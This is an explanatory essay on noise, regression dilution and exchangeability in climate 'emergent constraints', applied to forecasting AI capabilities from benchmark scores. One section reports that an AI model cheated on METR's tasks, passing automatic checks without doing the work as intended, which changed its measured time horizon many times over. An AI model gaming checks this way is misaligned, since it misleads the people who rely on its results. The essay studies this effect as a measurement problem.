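In the invented example, 20 models had predictor values with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the fitted slope was 2 K per unit. Suppose each value carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. Of the total variance of 0.09, noise accounts for 0.0225 and real differences between models for 0.0675. Real differences are therefore 75% of the variance, so the true slope is 2/0.75, or about 2.7. An exact observation of 1.3 then implies an ECS of 4.0 K instead of 3.8 K. Averaging four runs of each model would halve the noise to 0.075 and raise the fitted slope to about 2.5.

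Noise can also distort a slope in the other direction. Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2017), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, studied constraints in which the predictor is a region's present temperature and the target is its future warming, meaning future temperature minus present temperature. A run that happens to be too warm today has a predictor that is too high and a warming that is too low. With R runs per model, the expected slope is

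fitted slope = (true slope × V − N/R) / (V + N/R)

The extra term in the numerator biases the fitted slope towards −1, not towards zero as Sansom and colleagues describe. If V is 1 and N/R is 0.25, a true slope of 0 gives a fitted slope of −0.2, and a true slope of −0.5 gives −0.6. Noise can therefore create an apparent relationship where none exists or exaggerate a real one. One would expect negative slopes in the Arctic, where a colder model has more sea ice left to lose.

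### When the flat slope is the right one

Whether to correct the slope depends on the new observation. If a 21st model from the same population has a predictor value of 1.3 from a single noisy simulation, part of its excess over the average of 1.0 is probably noise, and the best estimate of its true value is 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 1.225. The true line gives an ECS of 3.8 K at 1.225. The flat line gives 3.8 K directly from 1.3, because its slope already allows for the noise.

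The scatter around the flattened regression line already includes noise in the predictor. That noise contributes 0.12 K² of the 0.25 K² variance, and the other 0.13 K² is real variation in ECS between models with the same true predictor value. The standard procedure then adds 0.09 K² for error in the observation. If that error is the same kind of noise as in the models' predictor values, the procedure counts it twice.

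| Treatment of the invented example | Slope | Estimate of ECS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure: flat slope, observation error added | 2.0 | 3.8 ± 0.6 K |
| Observation as noisy as the models, and the Earth resembles them | 2.0 | 3.8 ± 0.5 K |
| Exact observation | 2.7 | 4.0 ± 0.4 K |
| Noisy observation, with no assumption that the Earth resembles the models | 2.7 | 4.0 ± 0.5 K |

For the real Earth, the correct row depends on the source of the observation's error. Even a perfect satellite would record only one stretch of weather, so its measurement would contain about as much internal variability as a single simulation of the same length, and the second row would be nearly right. Researchers do need to add instrument errors, which have no counterpart in the simulations.

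### Estimating the noise and the line together

Researchers can correct for dilution only if they know the size of the noise. According to Williamson and colleagues, one group estimated it from 100 runs of a single model, while Nijsse and colleagues used every available repeat run in CMIP6. Both groups assumed that the models' variability resembles the Earth's.

A hierarchical model puts these pieces into one calculation. Bowman and colleagues (2018) used one to combine the uncertainty of the observation with that of the regression. Their approximate formula has the same form as the earlier one, with the scatter around the line plus the observation error multiplied by the slope, so it has the same double counting if the slope comes from noisy models. Sansom, and later Nijsse and colleagues, added a level for internal variability. Each run scatters around its model's long-term value, and the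 long-term values scatter around the line. Estimating both kinds of scatter together gives the slope for the long-term values rather than for the noisy runs.

Sansom and colleagues applied such a model to winter temperatures in the Arctic and nearby regions. They chose 13 CMIP5 models, one per modelling centre, with 50 historical runs in total. Two of the models had only one historical run each, so they estimated those models' variability from the others. The observations lowered the projected temperature by more than 2°C in some areas, and reduced the uncertainty of the warming by up to 30% where the relationship was strong.

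### Regressing in the other direction

Most researchers regress ECS on the predictor. In *A Bayesian framework for emergent constraints*, Renoult, Annan and colleagues (2020) instead regressed the predictor on ECS and combined the result with an explicit prior, a probability distribution for ECS set before using the observation. Their case studies used temperature changes in past climates.

The two regressions give different lines because each minimizes errors in a different direction. In the invented example, the predictor rises by 0.295 per degree of ECS in the reverse regression. Inverting that slope gives 3.4 K per unit of the predictor, compared with 2 K per unit for the usual line. An observation of 1.3 then implies an ECS of 4.2 K. Williamson and colleagues object that a constraint based on the reverse regression is biased for this reason.

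The objection holds only if the researcher reads the answer straight off the reversed line, which amounts to treating every ECS as equally likely beforehand. That gives 4.2 ± 0.7 K if the observation is as noisy as the models. If the prior is instead the models' own distribution of ECS, 3.2 ± 0.8 K, the reverse regression gives 3.8 ± 0.5 K, exactly the same as the usual line. The real disagreement is therefore about the prior. The usual regression contains an assumption that the Earth's ECS is distributed like the models', and the reverse regression makes the researcher state the assumption openly. The reverse line also has a practical advantage, since noise in the predictor doesn't flatten it. (Noise in the models' ECS values would.)

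Using a flat prior still requires choosing which variable it is flat in. Treating all predictor values as equally likely and using the ordinary regression line gives an ECS estimate of 3.8 K, while treating all ECS values as equally likely and using the reverse line gives 4.2 K.

Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, tested two priors on the predictor in the constraint based on temperature variability, Ψ. (This is a different Williamson from the author of the review.) The 66% range for ECS was 2.20–3.38 K with a flat prior and 2.19–3.41 K with a normal prior centred on 0.15, and the median was 2.80 K both times. The normal prior could hardly have changed anything, because its standard deviation was 1, more than 60 times the observation error of 0.016. The test shows that a vague prior is harmless, but a prior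 as narrow as the spread of the models could matter when the observation is poor. Here the observation error adds little in any case, since multiplying it by the slope of about 12 gives 0.19 K, compared with a scatter of 0.59 K around the line.

### Which observation?

Climate scientists often have several datasets for the same quantity, each with a different value. If one dataset put the invented predictor at 1.2 and another at 1.4, the standard line would give 3.6 K and 4.0 K. Schlund and colleagues point out that the choice of dataset can change a constraint.

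The spread between datasets is a rough measure of the observation error, but the datasets may have errors in common. Three reanalyses with values of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 have a standard deviation of 0.1. If their errors were independent, the error of their average would be about 0.06. Sansom and colleagues instead set the possible gap between the average reanalysis and the real climate to at least the full spread, 0.1 in this example, because sparse observations and faults in the weather models affect all the reanalyses. They also note that reanalyses and climate models have very similar numerical cores. A fault common to both could make the reanalyses agree with the climate models when both are wrong.

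Observations also have gaps in space and time. Williamson and colleagues write that researchers can fill these gaps by interpolation or remove the same places and times from the model output. The length of the record matters too, particularly when one year resembles the next. If yearly values have a correlation of 0.5 with the year before, 30 years contain roughly as much information about the average as 10 independent years.

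### Combining constraints that overlap

Combining the 19 published constraints on ECS narrows the range much less if their errors are correlated. Two estimates of 3.8 ± 0.6 K would combine to 3.8 ± 0.4 K if they were independent, but to 3.8 ± 0.57 K if their errors had a correlation of 0.8. Most of the cloud constraints are closer to the correlated case, because they measure related features of the same low clouds.

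Renoult and colleagues combined constraints in sequence, using the result of the first as the prior for the second. This is valid only if the errors are independent, so they chose a cold and a warm past climate, in which different processes dominate the temperature change. Brient (2020) used a simpler method that blends the published estimates into one smoothed histogram. This method cannot narrow the range when independent constraints agree, and it doesn't account for how much the constraints overlap.

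Bretherton and Caldwell (2020) described two methods for combining constraints that overlap. Method C estimates how the predictors vary together across models and then weights them all at once, as in multiple regression. It also restrains the weights, which would otherwise be unstable because the predictors are so strongly correlated. Method U is simpler. It uses only a few constraints that they regard as confirmed and ignores the correlations between them, so any remaining overlap makes the range too narrow.

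Both versions also let the user put less trust in every constraint by multiplying the ratio of explained to unexplained variance by a factor below 1. In the invented example, the line explains about 60% of the variance, a ratio of 1.5. A factor of 0.5 lowers the ratio to 0.75 and the explained share to 43%, and the scatter around the line grows from 0.5 to 0.6 K. The user has to choose the factor, because the data don't determine it. Including it in the calculation at least lets others see the user's doubt and try a different value.

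### Noise in a benchmark score

A benchmark score is also a noisy measurement. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. If a model has a 70% chance of solving a typical problem of this kind, its score has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 164) = 0.036

or about 3.6 percentage points. Two models whose scores differ by 4 points may well be equally good.

This calculation treats the problems as a random sample of programming tasks. Part of the error is then common to all models, because all are tested on the same 164 problems. If these happen to be easy, every model's score is a little too high, which shifts the regression line without flattening it. Only errors that differ from model to model flatten the line.

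The wording of the prompt and the test harness (the software that presents the questions and grades the answers) also add errors. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems greatly changed the scores. If prompts contribute an error of 3 points and harnesses 2 points, the total is √(3.6² + 3² + 2²), or about 5 points. More questions would reduce only the 3.6-point error. If one laboratory tested all the models, its harness would probably affect their scores similarly, but scores on public leaderboards may come from different set-ups.

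Wrong answer keys cause a more systematic error. If 5% of the keys are wrong and correct answers to those questions count as mistakes, a model that is right 70% of the time scores about 66.5% and a perfect model scores 95%. The ranking of models stays the same, but the fitted S-shaped curve approaches 100%, so the strongest models look weaker than they are.

The size of this effect depends on how much the models' true scores vary. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an error of 3.6 points flattens the slope by 3%. Among the strongest recent models, the standard deviation might be 5 points, and the same error would then flatten the slope by about a third.

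Kearns argues that observational scaling laws ignore measurement error and so fit their components too closely to the particular benchmarks. Measurement error matters less for the first principal component, which averages over many benchmarks, so independent errors partly cancel. It matters more for components that account for little of the variation, because noise makes up a larger share of them. The subtraction formula by Ruan and colleagues puts so much weight on XWinograd that a one-point error on that test moves the predicted accuracy from 50% to 58%.

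### Ceilings and extrapolation

Observational scaling laws work with logits. Near the top of a benchmark, sampling error grows in logits even though it shrinks in percentage points, which makes high scores look precise.

| Score on 164 questions | Wrong answers | Standard error in points | Standard error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82 | 3.9 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 49 | 3.6 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 8 | 1.7 | 0.36 |
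| 99% | 1 or 2 | 0.8 | 0.78 |

At 99% accuracy the error in logits is five times as large as at 50%, and the estimate depends on one or two mistakes. A few errors in the answer key would affect the scores more than any real difference between two models at this level. A saturated benchmark therefore gives the least information about the strongest models, the ones forecasters most want to compare.

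Regression dilution also causes larger errors when forecasters extrapolate. In the invented example, the flat and corrected lines differ by 0.2 K at a predictor value of 1.3 but by 0.6 K at 1.9, beyond the range of the models. The flat line allows for luck by pulling high values towards the average of the old models. This makes sense for another model from the same population, but a new language model is stronger because its developer built it to be, so forecasters should not assume that its high score was luck. A law fitted to noisy scores will tend to underestimate such a model. Ruan and colleagues' AgentBench predictions for the top fifth of models were somewhat low, as dilution would cause, but the test included so few models that other explanations are just as likely.

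Cai and colleagues used their framework to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. To avoid extrapolating, they allowed at most 180 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. For maths and for common sense, the best division lay at the edge of this range for all ten compute budgets they tried. For maths, six of the ten used the full 15 trillion tokens. These results depend on the chosen limits as much as on the fitted curve. The framework indicates which direction improves a skill, but the data contain no models far enough in that direction to show where the improvement stops.

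### One model, three time horizons

Noise in the target usually only widens the scatter, and testers can reduce it by running more tests. More tests do not reduce an error that comes from how testers define success. In June 2026 METR published a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated.

A cheating run passes the automatic check without doing the task as intended. Counting such runs as failures gives the lowest time horizon, and counting them as successes gives the highest. Leaving them out gives a result in between. Each choice is defensible for some purpose. Someone who wants to know how much work the model can be trusted to do should count cheating as failure. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so the lowest time horizon could understate its ability.

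The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. A line fitted from the capability index to the time horizon would be especially sensitive to this choice, because the newest model usually lies at the far right, where it has the most leverage. If ten models were evenly spaced along the line, one doubling apart, changing the last one from 11.3 to 270 hours would raise the slope by about 0.25 doublings per step.

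The two higher figures are also subject to a ceiling effect. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than those tasks, so METR can only estimate it by extrapolating a curve. METR had said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it did not regard the June figures as robust.

### Which predictions come with intervals, and did they hold?

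We can't check the published ranges for the Earth's ECS, but we can test the method on the CMIP6 models. The line relating ECS to low-cloud reflection in the CMIP5 models implies a 66% range of about ±0.6 K for a new model's ECS. The CMIP6 models were on average 0.42 K above the line, with a scatter of 1.05 K. If those errors are normally distributed, the range would have contained only about 40% of the new models. To contain 66% of them, it would have had to be nearly twice as wide.

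Predictions of AI capabilities rarely include a range. Cai and colleagues give 95% intervals, which they build by repeatedly drawing plausible values for the fitted coefficients, then a family effect consistent with the scores of the other models in the family, and finally a score from the expected scatter. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the simulated scores.

Nearly all of these intervals contained the actual score. With about ten test models and 12 benchmarks, well-calibrated intervals would miss about six times, so a few misses are no cause for concern. The data used for fitting included smaller models related to the test models, but Cai and colleagues removed every related model of the same size as the one they were predicting. The test scores came from the same leaderboards as the fitting data, so the test doesn't show whether the intervals would hold under a different test harness.

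*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* also gives a probability for its capability boundary, and that probability held over the following quarter on four of six benchmarks.

Epoch AI publishes 90% ranges for its capability index, such as 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. These ranges reflect uncertainty in estimating the index from benchmark scores, not error in using the index to predict anything else. At five index points per doubling, converting Gemini 3 Pro's range into a time horizon gives an upper end 2.6 times as long as the lower end. The scatter of individual models around the line adds further uncertainty.

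## Whether the real target belongs to the model population

The error bars in the previous section describe how far another model is likely to fall from the fitted line. Researchers who apply them to the Earth assume that the Earth is exchangeable with the models.

### What exchangeability means

Uncertain quantities are exchangeable for someone if shuffling their labels would not change that person's beliefs about them, so the joint probability p(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) is the same for every ordering of the y's. For example, before anyone tosses a bent coin ten times, there is no reason to expect heads on the third toss more than on the seventh, so the tosses are exchangeable. They are not independent for someone who doesn't know how bent the coin is, because nine heads in a row are good evidence that the tenth toss will be heads. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who judges quantities exchangeable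 can treat them as independent draws from one unknown distribution and learn about that distribution from the results.

In a regression, the assumption is conditional on the predictor. If two climate models had the same predictor value, a researcher who had not yet seen their ECS would have the same expectations for both, even knowing which was which.

The names often do make a difference. In *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, Annan and Hargreaves (2017) took nine pairs of CMIP3 models, each pair supplied by a single modelling centre. They tested whether the output of one model helps to identify the other among 24 unlabelled sets of simulated climate data. Guessing gives the right set a probability of 1/24, or about 0.04. Giving more probability to the sets closest to the known model raised this to about 0.09. They suggest giving each member of such a pair a weight of about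 0.7. The weighting hardly matters for a collection like CMIP3, but it would if a few models supplied most of the entries. Williamson and colleagues give the example of a collection in which only half the models include a nitrogen cycle, so a single line is unlikely to fit both halves.

### Where the regression uses it

The standard procedure applies the same judgement to the Earth. In the formula for the variance of a prediction, s²[1 + 1/M + …], the 1 accounts for the Earth's own distance from the line, but s is estimated entirely from the models, as are the intercept a and the slope b.

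According to Williamson and Sansom, a researcher who does this must believe that no real process missing from all the models would make the Earth behave recognizably differently from them. Anyone who can name such a process, or an error that the models share, should use a wider error bar than the standard one.

The assumption requires the Earth's ECS to be as close to the line as that of a model with the same D, the measure of large-scale mixing. The observed D was close to the top of the models' range, but that alone is no problem, because the assumption doesn't require the Earth to be an average planet.

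Williamson and Sansom also reject the textbook version of the assumption, in which the Earth is a random draw from the same distribution as the models. There is only one Earth, so they consider a frequency distribution for its ECS meaningless and treat the probabilities as degrees of belief.

### A separate line for the Earth

Their solution is to give the Earth its own intercept, slope and scatter:

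ECS of a model = a + bx, with scatter s

ECS of the Earth = A + Bx, with scatter S

The researcher's best guess is that A, B and S equal a, b and s, but each may differ by an uncertain amount. If all the differences are zero, the result is the standard constraint.

A slope for a single planet is an odd idea, since one point doesn't define a line. Williamson and Sansom suggest imagining that modellers keep improving their models and refitting the line with each generation. A and B are the values the line would eventually settle on. A researcher can then ask how far the line might move from one generation to the next, which is easier to think about.

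To set the amounts, the researcher states a level of confidence that the relationship holds in reality, using the IPCC's scale: "virtually certain" is 99%, "very likely" 90% and "likely" 66%. Half of the remaining probability becomes the chance that the Earth's slope has the opposite sign. For a bell curve, this fixes the standard deviation of B:

standard deviation of B = b / z

where z is 2.58, 1.64 or 0.95 for the three levels. Similar rules set the uncertainty in A and S. If there were no relationship at all, the estimate should fall back to what scientists believed beforehand, which Williamson and Sansom take to be 3 ± 1.5 K.

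They applied this to Ψ, the measure of temperature variability, whose fitted slope is 12.1 ± 2.6. The slope uncertainties in the table follow from the formula.

| Confidence in the relationship | Chance of the opposite sign | Standard deviation of the Earth's slope | 66% range for ECS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | Almost 0 | 2.6 | 2.20–3.38 K |
| Virtually certain | 0.5% | 4.7 | 2.19–3.43 K |
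| Very likely | 5% | 7.3 | 2.09–3.53 K |
| Likely | 17% | 12.6 | 1.81–3.79 K |
| Coin flip (50%) | 25% | 17.9 | 1.56–4.05 K |

A researcher should widen the standard range by about a fifth if they consider the relationship very likely to hold, and by two-thirds if they consider it only likely. Williamson and Sansom conclude that published constraints have understated their uncertainty, but not by enough to make them worthless.

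Even the coin flip gives a narrower range than their starting range of 1.5 to 4.5 K, and they take this as a warning. Stating any confidence is a scientific claim, so they advise against using the method for a relationship found by searching the models. One scientist told them by email that "nobody publishes an emergent constraint that doesn't correlate".

The ranges widen so little partly because Williamson and Sansom gave the errors in the intercept and slope of the Earth's line the same correlation (−0.95) as in a fitted line. With this correlation, the errors largely cancel near the middle of the data, where the observed Ψ lies. These settings leave the height of the Earth's line at that point uncertain by only about 0.2 K for "virtually certain" and 0.6 K for "likely". But a missing process could shift the whole line up or down. A shift like the 0.42 K seen for low-cloud reflection in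 CMIP6 would surprise someone who was virtually certain, although a single new generation of models produced it.

They repeated the analysis for four other constraints, using CMIP5 models. The table gives the 66% ranges.

| Predictor | Standard procedure | Very likely | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing index (S + D) | 3.59–5.02 K | 3.19–5.48 K | 2.61–6.04 K |
| Low-cloud reflection | 3.10–4.31 K | 2.90–4.55 K | 2.52–4.88 K |
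| Excess rain in the south-east Pacific | 2.66–4.14 K | 2.56–4.25 K | 2.27–4.54 K |
| Seasonal response of low cloud | 2.52–4.33 K | 2.53–4.30 K | 2.48–4.35 K |

The range for the mixing index more than doubles in width between the first column and the last. A plausible reason is that its observed value is far from the middle of the models, and an error in the slope matters more with distance from the middle. The range for the seasonal response of low cloud hardly changes, but its fitted slope was already so uncertain in CMIP5 that the rule added little or nothing, so the stable range is probably not a sign of strength.

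The standard range for the mixing index is centred on 4.3 K, but Schlund and colleagues got 3.42 K from the same index and the same generation of models. Choices about the data can therefore shift an estimate by about as much as serious doubt about the relationship widens its range.

### The 20 models again

In the invented example, the standard procedure gave 3.8 ± 0.6 K. Suppose a researcher thinks the Earth's line could differ from the models' line by 0.4 K at the average predictor value and by 1 K per unit in slope, where both figures are standard deviations. The observation of 1.3 is 0.3 above the average.

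| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Variance (K²) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | As before | 0.366 |
| Height of the Earth's line | 0.4² | 0.160 |
| Slope of the Earth's line | 1² × 0.3² | 0.090 |
| Slope combined with measurement error | 1² × 0.15² | 0.023 |
| Total | | 0.639 |

The square root is 0.8 K, so the estimate is now 3.8 ± 0.8 K, as wide as the raw spread of the 20 models. The estimate is this wide even though the researcher sees only about a 3% chance that the Earth's slope has the opposite sign, which puts confidence in the sign between "very likely" and "virtually certain".

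The constraint still adds information when these doubts are included. The raw spread of ±0.8 K also comes from models, so a researcher who doubts that the Earth follows the models' line should also doubt that it lies within their spread. The same two doubts widen the raw estimate from 3.2 ± 0.8 K to about 3.2 ± 0.9 K. The constraint narrows that uncertainty to ±0.8 K, a smaller gain than the cut from ±0.8 K to ±0.6 K without the added doubts, and it still raises the best estimate by 0.6 K.

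### Is the Earth one of the models or a relative?

These calculations reflect a more general disagreement about how the Earth relates to climate models. Many climate scientists used to assume that models scatter around the truth, because every group tries to simulate the real climate and their errors go in different directions. On this view, the average of many models should approach the truth.

Annan and Hargreaves point out that if models were scattered independently around the truth, the ECS values of 19 CMIP3 models would give a 95% range of 3.2 ± 0.3 K, and anyone could make the range as narrow as they liked by building more models, without learning anything new about the climate. The evidence is also against this assumption, because different models tend to have similar errors, and averaging more models doesn't remove the bias they share.

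James Annan and Julia Hargreaves proposed in 2010 that the Earth is instead statistically indistinguishable from the models. Annan explains the idea in a blog post, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010). Modellers make choices that reflect their uncertain beliefs about the climate, which may not be centred on the truth. But if their uncertainty is about as large as their error, the truth will be at some ordinary place within the models' range. The share of models with some property is then a fair estimate of the probability that the Earth has it, and the CMIP3 models give a 90% range for ECS of 2.1 to 4.4 K.

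Researchers can test this on today's climate by ranking the observed value at each place on the map among the models' values. With nine models there are ten possible ranks, and if the Earth is a typical member of the population, each should occur about 10% of the time. The models' range is too narrow if the observations are often above or below all nine models, and too wide if they are mostly in the middle. Annan and Hargreaves did this for temperature, rainfall and air pressure. The ranks were only slightly uneven, and the models' range was if anything too wide.

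This is good evidence against the common worry that models are too alike to cover the present climate. It is much weaker evidence about ECS, because modellers adjust their models to match today's observations, and a process that matters only in a warmer world would not affect the test. Annan accepts that the results don't show the models' predictions are good. In their 2017 paper, he and Hargreaves call it "still optimistic" to treat the models as independent samples of scientists' collective understanding.

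Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013), in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles*, treat the Earth as related to the models but not one of them. They require only that the models be second-order exchangeable, meaning that every model has the same expected value and variance, and every pair has the same covariance. This condition is weaker than full exchangeability because it covers only averages, variances and covariances (mogp-emulator software glossary, *Definition of Term*). The Earth is "coexchangeable" with the models, which means that it is related to each of them to the same degree.

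The three statisticians had set out the equations in a conference talk, *A new statistical framework for analysing multi-model ensembles* (2010). In their simplest form, these are

model j = M + Rⱼ

Earth = M + U

M is a "representative" model, Rⱼ is the departure of model j from it, and U is the Earth's departure, called the discrepancy. The researcher has to say how large U is likely to be. The other two views are special cases of these equations. The models scatter around the truth if U is zero, and the Earth is like one more model if U is as variable as the Rⱼ. The table applies this to the 20 invented models before any constraint.

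| Assumption | Standard deviation of U | Estimate of ECS |
|---|---|---|
| Models scatter around the truth | 0 | 3.2 ± 0.2 K |
| The Earth is like one more model | 0.8 K | 3.2 ± 0.8 K |
| The Earth differs from M more than the models do | 1.2 K | 3.2 ± 1.2 K |

Rougier and colleagues used their framework to reconstruct winter temperatures for 1980–1999 from 14 models and observations. They set the size of U from their judgement of the models' quality and checked the predictions against the measurements. They argue that having to state such judgements openly is an advantage.

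Nobody can make that check for ECS, so a critic can always call the chosen U arbitrary. Treating the Earth as one more model gives a definite answer without anyone having to pick a size for U, and it has passed a test on the present climate. But it assumes that U is exactly as variable as the R's, which is also a choice. That choice is hard to defend for ECS, because scientists already know of processes that the models leave out, and these could make U larger than the differences between the models. The framework of Rougier and colleagues is therefore better for ECS, even though its answer depends on a number that has to come from expert judgement.

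### The next model in a known family

In AI, whether the target belongs to the population depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. The easiest case is a new model from a family already in the data.

Such a model is close to exchangeable with other models in its family once the forecaster has allowed for size and training data, but not with all language models, because the forecaster can infer something about its strengths from its name. Cai and colleagues' framework accounts for this by estimating an effect for each family, and its intervals held up well for larger models in the same family.

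Suppose family effects have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logit scale, and models within a family vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a family's effect is well known, a prediction of 70% accuracy for one of its models has a one-standard-deviation range of 63% to 76%. For a new developer's first model, the forecaster has to include both kinds of variation, and the range widens to 59% to 79%.

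The name is only a rough guide, however. If a developer changes the training recipe but keeps the name, the new model may have less in common with its predecessors than with another developer's models.

### The strongest model so far

A frontier model, one of the strongest anyone has trained, differs from the fitted population in several ways, one of which is that the forecaster selected it. Choosing a model for its high benchmark scores does no harm if the scores are exact, because a regression already takes the predictor value into account, but it matters if the scores are noisy. If 20 models would each solve 80% of all possible programming problems, and their scores have independent errors typical of a 164-problem test, the best score will be about 85%. A forecaster who looks only at the top of a leaderboard will therefore overestimate the leader, even if it really is better than the other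 models.

The frontier model is also usually outside the range of the fitted data, so uncertainty about the slope matters more. Its developer may also have trained it in a new way. AI forecasters have an advantage over climate scientists here, because they can fit a separate line to each past generation of models and see how much it moved. Williamson and Sansom had to imagine how the line might move over future generations.

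Suppose four generations of models gave slopes of 0.20, 0.24, 0.17 and 0.23 doublings of METR's time horizon per point on Epoch AI's capability index, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. (Epoch AI's rule of thumb of five points per doubling is a slope of 0.20.) Suppose also that the line's height shifts by about 0.5 doublings between generations and that individual models scatter around the line by another 0.5.

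| Distance above the average fitted model | Uncertainty in doublings | Time horizon could be off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 20 points | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 40 points | 1.4 | 2.6 |

At 14 points a year, 40 points is nearly three years of progress. Four generations give only a rough estimate of how much a slope can change, and they include only the kinds of change that have already happened. A forecaster who measured these shifts before reasoning models appeared would probably have underestimated how large they could be.

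### Real work

Real work is further from the model population than any new model is, because it is a different target. A regression over benchmark scores predicts another benchmark score. Forecasting usefulness requires a second relationship, between benchmark scores and usefulness, and few studies have measured both.

METR has done some of this work for programming. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected the tools to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been about 20% faster. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which could already solve about half or more of the problems on SWE-bench Verified.

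The trial measured developers working with AI on code they knew unusually well, so it doesn't show that the benchmark scores were wrong. Its result is also out of date. In February 2026 METR reported that newer data pointed towards a speed-up, but said the estimate was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Their refusal creates a selection problem, since the tasks left in the study may be the ones where AI helps least.

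Another comparison is closer to what a forecaster needs because it applies both standards to the same work. In 2025 METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from such projects. The agent passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing solutions that METR reviewed was ready to use. Typical problems were missing documentation, too few tests and poor code quality. In a larger comparison that METR reported in March 2026, software maintainers reviewed agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers also rejecting some of the original human solutions.

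If the share of acceptable solutions stayed at one half, a forecaster could halve the predicted score, and a rise from 60% to 80% on the benchmark would mean a rise from 30% to 40% in usable work. But the share may change as models improve, because the tests don't measure documentation or code quality. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human programmer would, so some rejected solutions may have needed only a few corrections. A forecaster would need reviews of many models' work, repeated with each generation, to estimate the share of usable code from test scores by regression, with its own error bars.

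## What happens when models are optimized for the predictor

The share of usable code could also fall because developers train their models to pass the automatic tests. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, which gives them a reason to raise those scores in whatever way is easiest. Climate modellers do something related when they adjust their models until the simulated climate resembles the observed one. In both fields, such tuning can weaken, distort, or even create a relationship between predictor and target.

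### Agreement, inflation and ceilings

In the invented example of 20 climate models, the predictor has a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.78 with ECS. The fitted line has a slope of 2 K per unit and a scatter of 0.5 K, and the predictor's observed value for the Earth is 1.3.

Suppose every modelling group learns of the constraint and improves the clouds in its model until the predictor is close to 1.3, so the predictor's standard deviation across models falls to 0.1. If each model's ECS moves along the line as its predictor changes, the slope stays the same and the scatter stays at 0.5 K. The correlation still falls to 0.38, because the line now accounts for 0.2 K of variation in ECS, down from about 0.6 K. Statisticians call this range restriction.

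The constraint was right, but a researcher who tested it on the new models would probably reject it, because a correlation across 20 models must reach about 0.44 to pass the usual significance test. The modellers have built the constraint into their models, whose average ECS is now 3.8 K with a spread of about 0.5 K.

The scatter around the old line is a better check than the correlation, because range restriction doesn't change the scatter. For the low-cloud reflection constraint, the scatter nearly doubled from CMIP5 to CMIP6, and agreement among developers cannot explain that increase.

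If the groups instead raise their predictor values through changes that don't affect ECS, by amounts that vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.3, the fitted slope halves to 1 K per unit and the correlation falls to 0.55. Random noise in the predictor would have the same effect on the fit, but here longer simulations or more test questions would not help, because the inflation is present in every measurement.

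| | Original models | Developers agree on the observed value | Values inflated by unrelated amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the predictor | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Fitted slope (K per unit) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Scatter around the line (K) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Correlation | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The effect of the average inflation also depends on the new case. If the average is 0.3, the 20 climate models now have an average predictor value of 1.3, while their average ECS is still 3.2 K. The Earth's value is not inflated, so the observed value of 1.3 gives a prediction of 3.2 K instead of 3.8 K. In AI, the new case is usually another model from a developer with the same incentives. If a forecaster fitted the line to older, uninflated models, the forecast for a new model with a true value of 1.3 and a published value of 1.6 would be 4.4 instead of 3.8.

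Another problem is that benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%. On the hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, raising a model's capability from 1 to 2 lifts its score from 5% to 50%, but raising it from 3.5 to 4.5 lifts the score only from 98.9% to 99.9%. Near that ceiling, models that differ widely on the target have almost the same predictor value, so a line fitted through them is useless for predicting the target.

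### How climate modellers tune

Tuning is a routine part of building a climate model. Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017) describe in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* how modellers adjust single parameterizations, then whole components such as the atmosphere, and finally the full model. They polled 23 modelling centres in 2014, and 22 reported adjusting parameters to get the properties they wanted.

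The most important target was the planet's energy balance, which 70% of the centres rated as decisive. An error of 1 watt per square metre typically changes a model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 K. Clouds are the obvious thing to adjust, since their net cooling is about 20 watts per square metre, uncertain by several watts. Two-thirds of the centres frequently adjusted the formulas for cloud droplets and ice. In several models, for example, making ice crystals fall faster thins the ice clouds, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat.

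A shared target like this can tie distant regions together. Suppose a model absorbs 10 watts per square metre too much sunlight over a tenth of the globe, which adds 1 watt to the global average. Its developers could cancel this by brightening the clouds over another fifth of the globe by 5 watts per square metre. A model with twice the original error would need twice the correction. Across many models, the errors in the two regions would then be correlated, although no physical process connects them. (With more than two regions to adjust, the correlation could have either sign.)

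Something like this probably explains why the Southern Hemisphere's energy balance predicted ECS in CMIP3 but not in CMIP5. The link appeared only in models whose subtropical clouds were too bright. According to Caldwell and colleagues, this was true of most CMIP3 models but only half of the CMIP5 models. *Reexamining the relationship between climate sensitivity and the Southern Hemisphere radiation budget* (Grise and colleagues, 2015) found no physical explanation for the link.

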